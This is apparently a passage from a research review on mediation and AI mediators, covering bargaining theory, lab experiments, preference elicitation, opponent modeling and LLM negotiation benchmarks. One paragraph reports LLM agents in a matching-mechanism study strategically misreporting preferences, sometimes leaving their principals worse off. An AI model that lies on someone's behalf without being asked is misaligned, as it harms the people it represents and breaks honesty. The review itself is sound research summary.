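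Kydd deals with a different problem, that the parties may not believe what the mediator tells them. During the Falklands crisis of 1982, the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's leader, Leopoldo Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied: "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain and would have had reason to give it anyway. In 1999, by contrast, Slobodan Milosevic accepted NATO's terms over Kosovo after Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, warned that a ground attack was a serious possibility. (NATO had also been bombing Serbia for over two months by then.)

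In Kydd's model, neither side should believe a neutral mediator who warns that the other is ready to fight, because a mediator who cares only about preventing a fight has a reason to give that warning whether or not it's true. The warning is credible only from a mediator who is partly on the listener's side and would have told them if the opponent were bluffing. An AI mediator that a company has trained to maximize settlements is much like Kydd's neutral mediator, and a landlord would be right to discount its warning that the tenant is ready to sue.

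*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, however, combines a model with data on real conflicts and finds that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) finds that a mediator whose task is to build trust, rather than deliver warnings, needs a moderate stake in the issue itself. A mediator who favors one side will be ineffective, as will one who cares only about cooperation.

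### Confiding in a computer

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the model of Hörner and colleagues on 144 people, mostly undergraduates, in 12 sessions at Columbia University. Players divided 100 points under the rules described above, with new partners and newly assigned strengths in each round. Each player had a one in two chance of being strong in half the sessions, and a one in three chance in the other half.

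After ten practice rounds without communication, everyone played under three conditions. In direct talks, the players each claimed to be strong or weak, or said nothing, and then made their demands. With a computer mediator, they sent the same kinds of messages privately to a program that followed the theoretically best rule. The researchers explained the rule and kept it on a screen in front of everyone. With a human mediator, a third participant received the messages and could propose any of the permitted splits or quit. The mediator earned 60 points if both sides accepted, 40 for quitting and 20 if either side refused. Half the sessions began with direct talks and half with the computer.

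| | Direct talks | Human mediator | Computer mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (half strong) | 31% | 38% | 57% |
| Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | 30% | 49% | 64% |
| Rounds that ended in peace (half strong) | 57% | 50% | 55% |
| Rounds that ended in peace (a third strong) | 49% | 40% | 46% |

Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to their opponent. Strong players mostly told the truth to both. But the computer did not make peace more likely. In theory, it could have achieved peace in 87.5% of rounds when half the players were strong and in 78% when a third were. The human mediators did significantly worse than direct talks.

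The computer's rule failed partly because it left no margin for error. When half the players were strong, a strong player who received a 50–50 proposal could expect to do equally well by accepting or fighting, so any suspicion that weak players were lying made fighting the better choice. Many weak players were lying, and strong players who had reported honestly rejected more than a third of these proposals. False claims of strength also made the computer quit more often.

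When only a third of players were strong, the best rule involved no blurring, but peace still fell short. Weak players again lied, and some strong players hid their strength, then refused the even split they were offered. They lost nothing by refusing, because they could expect just as much from a fight. In both versions, over 90% of strong players and 64% of weak ones lost less than 5% of their potential earnings by departing from their best strategy, but together these small mistakes led to many fights.

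Casella and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that honesty and acceptance are clearly better than the alternatives, even if this makes peace slightly less likely in theory. That seems sensible for any mediator, because real parties won't calculate their payoffs exactly. The results also suggest that researchers shouldn't judge an AI mediator by how much people confide in it, since people in this study confided more but fought just as often.

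### Newer experiments, with people and with AI agents

Random noise can also encourage honesty. If a mediator sometimes garbles messages, listeners react to them less strongly, so speakers have less to lose by being honest. *Mediated talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2023) compared messages sent directly with messages sent through a noisy channel and found that the noisy channel can help people share information. According to Casella and colleagues, the noisy channel also raised payoffs moderately.

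Trust in the mediator may matter more than the rule. Brunetti, Ferreira and Tarroux, in *When Does Mediation Work?*, had people bargain after a task in which it was unclear whether effort or luck had produced the results. A mediator's recommendations did not systematically lead to more agreements, faster ones or fairer ones. Preliminary results suggest that people who trusted the mediator did better on all three counts, though trusting people may be easier to reach agreement with anyway. Belarouci, Lenglin and Suchon (2025), in *Conciliation, Social Preferences, and Pre-Trial Settlement*, tested a neutral conciliator who could suggest settlements but could not filter information. On average, the conciliator did not make bargaining more likely to succeed, but the parties agreed faster and with fewer offers.

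Good results from an AI mediator don't necessarily mean people were candid with it. Hale and Gratch paid bonuses that encouraged people to stick to their stated priorities, so the experiment didn't test whether people would misstate fixed priorities to get a better deal.

The party talking to an AI mediator may also be an AI system acting for someone. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) had LLM agents submit rankings to procedures that assign people to places, such as places at schools. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives an advantage to people who rank a place first, an applicant can gain by listing a safe choice above the one they really want. Agents given everyone's preferences and the number of places misreported their rankings strategically. Under a more complicated procedure that was also open to manipulation, the agents' false reports often left them worse off.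 Someone represented by such an agent could therefore get a worse result because of a lie they never asked for.

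## How can an AI system elicit or infer interests?

An AI system can learn about the parties' interests by interviewing them, asking them to choose between packages of terms, studying their offers and messages, or showing them a summary to correct. A guarded party's offers may reveal a good deal, but even an honest tenant may leave out the fact that would settle the dispute because nobody asked about it. Most of these methods can only estimate how much a party cares about issues that somebody has already listed.

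### Choosing the next question

In a structured interview, the system starts from a party's demands and asks about reasons, priorities and limits. It produces a list of interests, a rough ranking, and a note of what the party would do without a deal. The simplest systems follow a fixed agenda, as in the eight-phase roommate interview that Bergen and Kraus built. More complex systems choose each question by estimating how much the answer would reveal.

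Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, describe a way to do this with an ordinary LLM:

1. The LLM lists possible explanations, and the system throws out any that conflict with the answers so far.
2. The LLM writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, the LLM estimates how likely each answer would be if a given explanation were true.
4. The system works out which question should teach it the most, asks it, records the answer and starts again.

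The quantity in the last step is the expected information gain. It equals the uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the right explanation were known. It is usually measured in bits, and a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers has one bit of uncertainty.

Suppose the system has four equally likely explanations for why the tenant wants to stay until the end of June: the builder is late, the tenant is still looking for a flat, the children have exams, or the tenant has booked a removal van for 30 June.

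| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the system knew the reason | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you want to stay until the end of June? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do you prefer coffee to tea? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is it because of the children's exams? | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Do you have a flat that is ready now? | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The answer to the coffee question is hard to predict, but it has nothing to do with June. A system that looked only for unpredictable answers would rate the coffee question as highly as the one about the flat. When Choudhury and colleagues tried this shortcut on people's taste in films, it worked no better than telling an LLM to ask informative questions.

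Most of the tests used the game 20 Questions. With 100 animals to guess, GPT-4o succeeded 45% of the time when told to ask informative questions and 93% of the time with the full procedure. When it chose by its own judgment from the same kind of candidate questions, it succeeded 70% of the time. Without the step that throws out contradictory explanations, it succeeded only 25% of the time, so keeping track of earlier answers accounted for much of the benefit.

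In the film test, 200 simulated users each answered five multiple-choice questions. The procedure improved the recommendations, but less dramatically. Like tastes in film, and unlike animals, a tenant's reasons overlap and come in degrees. The models tested are several generations old, and current ones may need less help.

An LLM can also become too specific too soon. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025), LLMs questioned simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. One user wanted restaurant recommendations for Mumbai and avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then the type of restaurant, then dietary restrictions, so it learned on its third question that the user avoided spicy food. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, asked about cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region, and festivals before asking about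 dietary restrictions on its fifth question. Success rates ranged from 32% to 98% and generally fell as the number of hidden preferences rose.

*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) proposes training a model to ask broad questions before specific ones. An LLM removes details from a user's profile one at a time, starting with the most specific, and writes a question that would recover each detail. The model being trained learns from this sequence in reverse, so it asks about someone's favorite genre before asking about a particular artist.

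Questions also take up the party's time. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models an LLM that asks about some of a user's preferences and guesses the rest from information about users in general. In this model, each extra question and each wrong guess leaves the user worse off. Guessing may be sensible when recommending a restaurant, but in a mediation it could mean assuming that the tenant wants what a typical parent wants.

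It is safer to skip questions whose answers could not change the proposal. For *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on clarifying questions, GPT-5 wrote 54 questions, and two researchers kept the 18 they rated most likely to reveal a preference that mattered to the decision.

### Choosing between packages

Human mediators already ask parties to choose between hypothetical packages. A system that has a list of issues and possible outcomes can use those choices to estimate how much weight each party gives each issue.

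Suppose the system is estimating how many of the 100 points the tenant puts on the date. It first asks whether the tenant would rather stay until 30 June and lose the deposit, or leave on 31 May with all of it. The tenant chooses June, so the date is worth more than 50 points. The system then changes the second package to leaving on 20 June with the whole deposit. The tenant prefers this to staying until 30 June without it, so the date is worth less than 75 points. Finally, the system moves the departure to 12 June, and the tenant chooses 30 June again, so the date is worth more than 62.5 points. The three answers have narrowed the range to between 62.5 and 75, and the true figure is 70.

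A mediator may not need this much precision. If it already knows that the landlord puts only 20 points on the date, the tenant's first answer is enough for it to find the trade worth 150 points.

*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) describes a more general procedure that also uses earlier answers to choose each new comparison. It assumes that the person has one true set of preferences and never answers by mistake. If the procedure doesn't allow for error, a tenant who misreads the second question will then be asked only about values on the wrong side of 75. Slovic's gamblers chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, which suggests that assuming consistent preferences is optimistic.

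*LILO* (2025), which uses an LLM to interpret people's comments on different options, found that having the LLM compare two options gave more reliable estimates than having it score each one. It cites similar findings about people. But consistent answers can still produce the wrong weights.

If leaving before the end of June is worth nothing to the tenant, for example, the tenant will honestly choose 30 June every time, and after three answers the system will conclude that the date is worth more than 87.5 points. It will then predict that the tenant would give up the whole deposit to leave on 5 June instead of 31 May, although those extra days are worthless to the tenant. The system makes this mistake because it assumes that each day adds the same value.

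The value of one issue can also depend on another. Storage for the furniture helps only if the tenant leaves early, so no fixed number of points for storage is right for every package. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, argue that for this reason simple weights are often too crude for real negotiations. Allowing for these connections makes the search harder, since eight yes-or-no issues produce 256 packages. But if one of the eight is the only link between a group of four and a group of three, a mediator can set that issue to yes and then to no, and search the two groups separately each time, which takes 48 evaluations.

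### Inferring priorities from offers

Computer scientists use the term "opponent modeling" for learning about a negotiator from their offers, because they usually build it into software that negotiates against somebody. A mediator can use the same techniques to model each party.

One approach is to count how often each option appears in a party's offers. If the tenant's offers keep changing on the deposit but always include 30 June, the date probably matters more to the tenant. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) assumes that the opponent prefers the options it offers most often, and estimates the weight of each issue by comparing successive batches of offers. *ChargingBoul* (2025) describes a negotiating program that also relies on frequencies and updates them after every offer.

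Another approach uses Bayes' rule, which says how much to change a belief after seeing new evidence. Suppose the system is considering two hypotheses about the tenant, that the date matters most and that the deposit matters most. It gives each a probability of 0.5. The tenant then offers to give up the deposit in exchange for staying until the end of June. Bayes' rule is:

P(date | offer) = P(offer | date) × P(date) ÷ [P(offer | date) × P(date) + P(offer | deposit) × P(deposit)]

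Here P(offer | date) means the probability that the tenant would make this offer if the date mattered most. If that probability is 0.7, and the probability under the other hypothesis is 0.2, the calculation is:

(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.35 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 0.78

Now suppose tenants often bluff about what they care about, so the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The same offer raises the system's belief only to 0.25 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.56. The system would need six such offers to become as confident as one offer made it in the first case, and each would have to be new evidence, because an offer repeated word for word adds very little.

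The answer depends heavily on the probabilities in the formula, which aren't known for real tenants. In *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) got theirs by assuming that negotiators start with their favorite outcome and concede steadily. On a scale from 0 to 1, they expected an offer in round *t* to be worth about 1 − 0.05*t* to the person making it, which is 0.70 by round six.

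The tenant's offer in round six would be worth exactly 0.70 to someone who put 70 points on the date, but 0.30 to someone who put 70 on the deposit. Hindriks and Tykhonov used a bell curve to turn such differences into probabilities. If the curve's standard deviation is 0.25, the offer is 3.6 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, close to the ratio of 0.7 to 0.2 above. If the system is much less sure how the tenant bargains and uses 0.6, the ratio drops to 1.25, as in the bluffing example.

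The number of hypotheses grows quickly with the number of issues. Hindriks and Tykhonov considered every possible ranking of the issues, and assumed that a party's preference on each issue rises across the range of options, falls, or peaks partway. Four issues have 24 rankings. Even if each issue has only one possible peak, there are three possible shapes per issue and 81 combinations across the four, which makes 1,944 hypotheses. Yet a negotiation typically has only about 5 to 30 moves, and each gives little information.

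Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, note that people may exchange as few as ten offers, while software agents can exchange thousands in under a minute. People can make up for the small number of offers by telling each other what they want. A mediator who studied only the offers in a typical human dispute would ignore most of the evidence about the parties' interests.

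### Adding what the parties say

Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, combined both kinds of evidence. An LLM records what each message refers to (an issue, an option or a comparison between two of them) and whether the speaker favors or opposes it. The system then calculates how likely that statement would be under each hypothesis. In their model, the probability that a party calls an issue important equals that issue's share of the weight.

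A tenant who puts 70 points on the date has a 0.7 probability of saying that the date is what matters, and one who puts 30 points on it has a 0.3 probability of saying so. If the tenant says this, the statement together with the sincere offer raises the system's belief that the date matters most from 0.78 to 0.89.

This calculation treats the offer and the statement as independent evidence under each hypothesis. But a tenant who makes a misleading offer will probably say something misleading to support it, so the system will count the same bluff twice. Konishi and colleagues assume that statements are broadly truthful. They suggest that a later version could give less weight to words that conflict with offers, although this wouldn't catch someone whose misleading words match their offers.

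They tested the method on AI agents playing six stakeholders in the construction of a sports facility. The agents, all running on GPT-4.1, had 24 rounds to settle five issues. Of 720 possible deals, only three were acceptable to everyone. The researchers ran 500 negotiations with each method, and these are the results when every agent used it:

| How the agents estimated each other's preferences | Negotiations in which all six agreed |
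|---|---|
| From offers and statements | 62% |
| From offers alone | 56% |
| No explicit estimate | 37% |
| An LLM guessed the scores directly | 32% |

Accuracy doesn't fully explain these results. The LLM's direct guesses were almost as accurate on average as the combined method's estimates (mean squared errors of 163 and 159), but led to the fewest agreements. Konishi and colleagues think their method did better partly because its errors were more evenly spread across the parties. Using statements improved the lead negotiator's estimates for four of the other parties but worsened them for the fifth.

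The case where only the lead negotiator estimated the others' preferences may be more relevant to mediation, since a mediator works alone. In that case, all six agreed 46% of the time with statements and 45% without. The method also doesn't estimate reservation values, so it can show the mediator what a party would prefer but not what it would refuse.

Some systems predict how a party will respond without estimating weights. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), an LLM reads the negotiation so far, summarizes how the other side behaves, and then plays that side to predict its response. A mediator could use this to test a proposal on a simulated tenant before showing it to the real one.

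Predicting a response may be more useful for reaching deals than identifying preferences. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to infer what the other side wants, choose a move and anticipate the reply. How well negotiations went was related to the model's ability to predict the other side's next move, but not to its ability to infer what the other side wanted. A system could therefore become better at closing deals without learning much about why people want them.

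An AI system can also model a party accurately and fail to use the model. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that LLM negotiators with information about their counterparts had a fairly accurate picture of the other side's preferences midway through the negotiation, but still tended to make small adjustments around an early price instead of searching for trades. A mediator needs a separate step that compares the two party models and looks for trades.

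### Showing the party a summary

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) argues that a system should show people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it, because the same choice can fit several preferences. In the paper's example, a student who chose Brown University over Penn State probably liked the small classes, but the choice also fits a preference for names that come earlier in the alphabet.

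One system first asks an LLM for reasons someone might choose each option in many pairs, then condenses these reasons into a short list of dimensions, such as privacy or respect for tradition. It uses a person's choices to estimate how much they care about each dimension. After each choice, it shows the person its three strongest inferences in plain words. In one version of an experiment, people could affirm or remove an inference, and in another they could change its strength, for example from "like" to "indifferent".

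The researchers tested this on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, with 20 choices each. They measured how well the system predicted choices it hadn't used to estimate each person's preferences.

| Type of correction | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm or remove | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 (not significant) |
| Change the strength | +2.3 | +2.6 |

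Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, which is encouraging for mediators because they rarely see many in a dispute. But people preferred the summaries based on their corrections in all four cases. In one, film-watchers who affirmed or removed inferences clearly liked their summaries better, even though this was the only case where corrections didn't improve predictions of which films they would pick.

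This is a problem for any test that relies on the party accepting the mediator's summary of their interests, even if they accept it again a week later. The mediator could also use the summary to predict which of two new packages the party will choose, then ask them to choose. If the tenant agrees that the children's beds are the main concern but turns down a mid-June move that includes a place for the children to sleep, the summary is probably missing something.

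### An issue that nobody listed

Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses on the system's list. Suppose the tenant would be much more flexible about June if the landlord apologized for ignoring three letters about damp. If the list omits the apology, the probabilities for the date and the deposit still add up to 1, and each new offer may make the system more confident in one of them.

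| Method | What the system needs | What it can find | Can it find the apology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | A willing party and some time | Reasons, priorities and limits | Yes, with open questions |
| Packages | Listed issues and outcomes | Weights | No |
| Offers | A series of offers | Weights, sometimes reservation values | No |
| Dialogue | Messages and listed issues | Weights | Only if it keeps remarks that fit no listed issue |
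| Summary | A draft reading of the party | Errors and omissions | Yes, if the party can add to it |

The format of a question or a correction can prevent people from raising an interest the system hasn't anticipated. Choudhury and colleagues restricted their system to multiple-choice questions because these make uncertainty easier to calculate. A tenant who has to choose between the builder, the flat search, the exams and the van can't mention the damp. Similarly, people in the experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues could correct only what the system had inferred about ten dimensions. In a drafting system such as the Habermas Machine, by contrast, people criticize the text in their own words.

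De Lima and Yang (2026) argue in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* that information gain is the wrong measure for interviews of this kind. A recruiter may learn one bit by asking whether a candidate would relocate and another by asking whether they prefer coffee to tea, but only the first is much use. A recruiter who works through a checklist of former employers and programming languages may also never hear an unexpected fact that would prompt new questions.

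They also found that the choice of LLM affects how many topics an interview covers. They ran simulated interviews of 100 steps in which the model picked the most promising of seven possible views to ask about. The interviews covered an average of 23 topics with one model and 45 with another, although both drew on the same material. A model that stays on one topic may learn a lot about June and never ask about the letters.

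Several of the larger models moved on from what they had already confirmed when the prompt said that repeated information was less valuable. Without that instruction, they mostly rated repeated information as highly as before, even when they could see the earlier answers.

A mediator can invite tenants to raise unlisted issues by ending the interview with a question such as "What else has gone wrong between you and the landlord?" and leaving a blank space under the summary. Some tenants will mention the letters. Others will leave the space empty because they gave up on getting an answer months ago, so the mediator may learn about the damp only by asking the landlord the same question.

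## How accurately do language models read hidden priorities?

Any method would struggle with a tenant who never mentions the letters about damp. LLMs also struggle with an easier task, where every issue is already listed and the model only has to work out which ones matter most to each party. Researchers can measure accuracy on this task exactly if LLMs also play the parties, because the researchers then set each party's priorities themselves and can check the model's answers against them.

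*Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) is a thorough test of this kind. It used 40 imaginary deals, each either a job offer or a supply contract. Every deal had five issues with five possible outcomes each, and each side had a private table of 100 points. The two sides could trade across two of the issues, conflicted on one, wanted the same outcome on another, and cared little about the last. Pairs of LLM agents negotiated each deal four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. Two model families swapped seats, and the agents were told either to be honest about their priorities or that they were free to misrepresent them.

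The agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, usually in about six turns, and their conversations read well. But only 0.7% of the agreements were efficient, meaning that no other deal would have made one side better off without hurting the other. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of deals, the agents failed to settle on the best outcome for the compatible issue. Human pairs made the same mistake in Thompson's simulation, but less often.

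The agents lost 20.5% of the joint value, compared with 24.1% for a package picked at random from those both sides would accept. They therefore gained a little from talking, but on the compatible issue they did no better than random choice, which misses the compatible outcome 75.2% of the time. Dishonesty doesn't explain much of the loss. Agents told to be honest lost 19.5% and those allowed to mislead lost 21.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

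### What the reader got right

Li and colleagues then held the transcripts fixed and had an LLM read each one from each party's perspective and report what the other party wanted. It identified the other party's top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When it ranked all five issues, it put about three-quarters of the possible pairs in the right order, compared with half for guessing. It recognized the compatible issue as compatible only 36.9% of the time.

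The reader also misjudged when a party would walk away. Each party's reservation value, the lowest score it would accept, was 30% of its maximum score, and the reader's estimates were off by an average of 22.9 points out of 100. Nearly all the estimates must have been too high, because describing a party as senior rather than junior raised them by 1.10 points and raised the errors by 1.09. A mediator with the same bias would underestimate how far the parties could compromise, and might give up on a deal that both would have accepted.

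Half the reader's answers were wrong, and its confidence gave little indication of which ones. Its confidence averaged 0.537 when it had the top priority right and 0.520 when it had it wrong, so no sensible threshold would separate the two. The errors would matter less if one did, because a mediator could then rely on the confident readings and ask the party about the rest. As it is, a mediator that asks only when its confidence is low will leave many of its mistakes unchecked.

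### A reader with a stake of its own

In the arm of the experiment closest to mediation, a reader who had taken no part in the talks identified the top priority from the transcripts 53.8% of the time. This is statistically indistinguishable from the result for a participant, although a mediator might be expected to do better because negotiators have a reason to see the other side's priorities through their own.

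The uninvolved reader still had a private table of points, supposedly because it had an interest in deals of this kind. Li and colleagues changed that table while keeping every word and offer in the transcript the same. They also tried changing the party's tone and status:

| Who read the transcript, or what changed | Top priority identified |
|---|---|
| A participant | 51.2% |
| An uninvolved reader | 53.8% |
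| An uninvolved reader with the same priorities as the party | 66.6% |
| An uninvolved reader with opposite priorities | 51.6% |
| A participant, after the party's messages became more assertive | 52.5% |
| A participant, after the party's messages became more accommodating | 47.2% |
| A participant who believed the party was senior, or junior | 52.8% for both |

Changing only the reader's own stake shifted its accuracy by 15 percentage points. The reader was evidently filling gaps in the evidence with its own priorities, which psychologists call projection. When its priorities happened to match the party's, it got the right answer without any insight into the party. Similarly, a mediator who had just lost a deposit might read a tenant's messages and conclude that the deposit mattered most to the tenant.

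This also inflates scores on some tests of social understanding. A model will score well on a benchmark when most of the characters have the preferences it would state in their place. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to a mediator, because every reader in the experiment had a stake. A mediator has no points to win in the dispute over the flat, so it may do better. But it might project other priorities onto the tenant, such as those of a typical tenant or of the landlord it has just interviewed. Li and colleagues suggest making a model commit to a view of the other party before it sees its own points table. A mediator could similarly write down its reading of the tenant before it opens the landlord's file.

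Tone had a smaller effect, but one that should worry anyone mediating between a loud party and a quiet one. An LLM rewrote the messages in a firmer or softer style without changing the offers, and accuracy was about five points lower for a party whose messages were softened.

Li and colleagues also asked each agent what the other party believed about it. The agents' answers matched what the other party had reported 72.5% of the time, even though those reported beliefs were right only 51.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the agents follow the conversation much better than they infer what the speakers are thinking. They may be right, but the 72.5% is less impressive than it looks because a single LLM answered all the questions. It was predicting how another copy of itself had read the same transcript, and copies of a model tend to agree.

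The other readings also show only what one model can do. Li and colleagues do not name that model or the two model families that negotiated, so it is hard to say how far these models are behind the current best.

Small models can improve somewhat with training. Hua and colleagues, who published a training method called SocialRL in August 2026, tested Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop. Before training, it identified the other side's private preferences exactly 61.8% of the time. After learning from negotiations in which GPT-5.2 wrote out its reasoning about the other side, it did so 63% to 71% of the time, depending on the game. The same training raised its accuracy at predicting the other side's next move from 54% to about 84%. These percentages aren't comparable with the 51.2% above, because the games differ. In one of them, each party ranks only food, water and firewood,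 which leaves six possible orders.

Hua and colleagues also tried instructing the untrained model to state, before each move, what the other side wanted and how it would respond. The model's average result fell from 0.454 to 0.353 on a scale from 0 to 1. Evidently, having to model the other party can worsen the results of a system that isn't good at it.

### Knowing the priorities and missing the trade

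*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, from May 2026, shows what LLM negotiators do when they know the other side's priorities, as a mediator would if it had read them correctly. Two agents running on Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, color, delivery and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of what mattered to the other side. The researchers ran 100 negotiations under each condition and later repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1.

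By the middle of the talks, informed buyers scored above 0.7 on a measure of whether the priorities they mentioned in their private reasoning were among the seller's actual top five. But the information often helped the other side more. When only the seller had a list of the other side's priorities, the seller's average result fell from 0.446 to 0.402, and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. For example, when a seller gave way on the model or the interior, the final price was almost the same as when the buyer had given way.

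The researchers then required both agents to name, before every offer, something they would concede and something they wanted in return. This made individual offers look more like trades, but the final deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%.

This is consistent with *Mind or Message?* because the experiments test different steps. A negotiator has to find out the other side's priorities and then build a deal from them. The agents that Li and colleagues studied had to do both, and the reading tests show that they failed at the first step about half the time. In the car negotiations, the researchers did the first step for the agents, who then had trouble with the second. The second problem may also appear in the data from Li and colleagues. Negotiations with more accurate readings than average lost 20.0% of the joint value, and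 the others lost 21.3%, so better understanding went with only slightly better deals.

A mediator should judge the car results by how much the two sides gain in total, rather than by how much the seller gains. When both sides had the list, their agreements were closer to efficient, but they failed to agree in 13% of negotiations instead of 5%. If a failure counts as zero for both sides, the average joint result was about 1.05 without the lists and 1.01 with them, so there was no overall gain.

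Agents can propose a workable deal and still fail to end with one. Konishi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to simulate six-party negotiations over a sports facility. When agents had no explicit method for estimating preferences, in 97% of negotiations they proposed at least one deal that enough parties would accept, but only 76% of negotiations ended with such a deal.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group. One of them chose which of four plans to put to a vote. It could see exactly how many points each plan would give every group, so it didn't have to guess their priorities. A plan passed only if all three voted for it, and two of the four would have left every group better off than if no plan passed. In one game, a representative asked for a plan that would give the groups 51, 58 and 60 points. The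 proposer instead offered one that would give them 77, 33 and 71. The group due to get 33 voted no, and each group ended up with about 42.

Only 6 of 60 games ended in a plan that helped everyone, although a proposer picking at random would have offered such a plan in about half of the games. When Ali added a column showing how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The proposer could have worked out everything in that column from the payoffs.

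The proposer was trying to get as much as possible for its own group, and a mediator would not have that incentive. Still, it would be safer to have an ordinary program search for trades, since it can list every package and mark those that leave both sides better off. The LLM can do the interviewing and explaining, where it is harder to replace.

### Newer models

The best recent models do much better at the second step. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models in November, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. In one game, two copies of a model each held a stock of two resources and could swap units. Each knew its own values. The researchers also told it either which resource the other side valued more, or exactly how much the other side valued each one. The table shows how much of the maximum possible gain four of the models achieved:

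| Model | Told the ranking | Told the exact values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

GPT-6 Sol found nearly all the value with only a ranking of the other side's priorities, and did worse with exact values. Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did better with the ranking, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna needed the exact values to find good trades. Exact values let an agent calculate how far it can push the other side before the deal stops being worth accepting, and several models given them made more counteroffers that increased their own share but shrank the total. A mediator may therefore do harm by passing on all its information, even if it is accurate, and the right amount to share depends partly on which model receives it.

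*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026) also reports encouraging results, from simulated supply-chain bargaining with private information. The flagship models tested always reached a deal and lost only 1.11 percentage points of the possible value. So in at least some kinds of negotiation, LLMs no longer typically lose a fifth of the joint value.

But these results are weak evidence of how accurately models read hidden priorities. Erdogan and colleagues gave the agents the ranking, and with two resources the only thing to learn is which one someone values more. A dispute with five issues has 120 possible rankings, and the mediator isn't told which one is right. The reading test in *Mind or Message?* would be simple to repeat with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. They would probably score well above 51%, but how far above is a guess until somebody runs the test.

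### Putting an LLM in the mediator's chair

All these agents were bargaining for themselves or reading a transcript afterwards. Two benchmarks have an LLM mediate while other LLMs play the parties.

The earlier study, *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, October 2025), used six teaching cases from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer are deadlocked over a contract for a new drug. Claude Sonnet 4 played the parties, and GPT-4.1 played the mediator, deciding when to step in and what to say. One version of the mediator had only basic instructions. A more elaborate version first looked for misperceptions, strong emotions, faulty reasoning and poor communication, then drafted three possible responses and chose among them.

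GPT-4.1 also scored how far the parties agreed, and the researchers compared the last ten turns with the first ten. These are the average increases, with 30 conversations behind each figure:

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Elaborate mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| No particular style | 11.4% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
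| Competing | 6.8% | 7.0% | 10.7% |

The elaborate mediator helped when the parties were competing, and perhaps a little when they were accommodating. It made no difference for parties who had no particular style. Parties who avoided difficult topics made more progress without a mediator, possibly because the mediator kept bringing up what they were trying to avoid.

The study directly checks how accurately GPT-4.1 reads speakers' stated positions, but not their underlying interests. To follow the talks, the model recorded where each speaker stood on each topic. Human annotators accepted 83.5% of these records, rejected 11% and were unsure about the rest. A mediator that misreports stated positions this often will also have trouble identifying the reasons behind them.

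*SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026), released in June, is a larger benchmark. An AI research agent searched the web for real conflicts in eight fields, from hospital closures to international disputes, and GPT-5.4 turned them into 40 fictional cases. Each party had a fallback, a stance on every topic and 100 points to divide among the topics. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the parties, with instructions to pursue their interests without stating their priorities directly.

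Unlike the mediator that Hale and Gratch tested, this one saw only the background, the list of topics and the conversation, so it had to infer the priorities or do without them. The researchers kept only cases in which the parties had failed to agree on their own in each of three attempts, then ran each case under 15 conditions. Some conditions made the parties more competitive or more emotional, while others included a third party, a longer history or a cultural difference.

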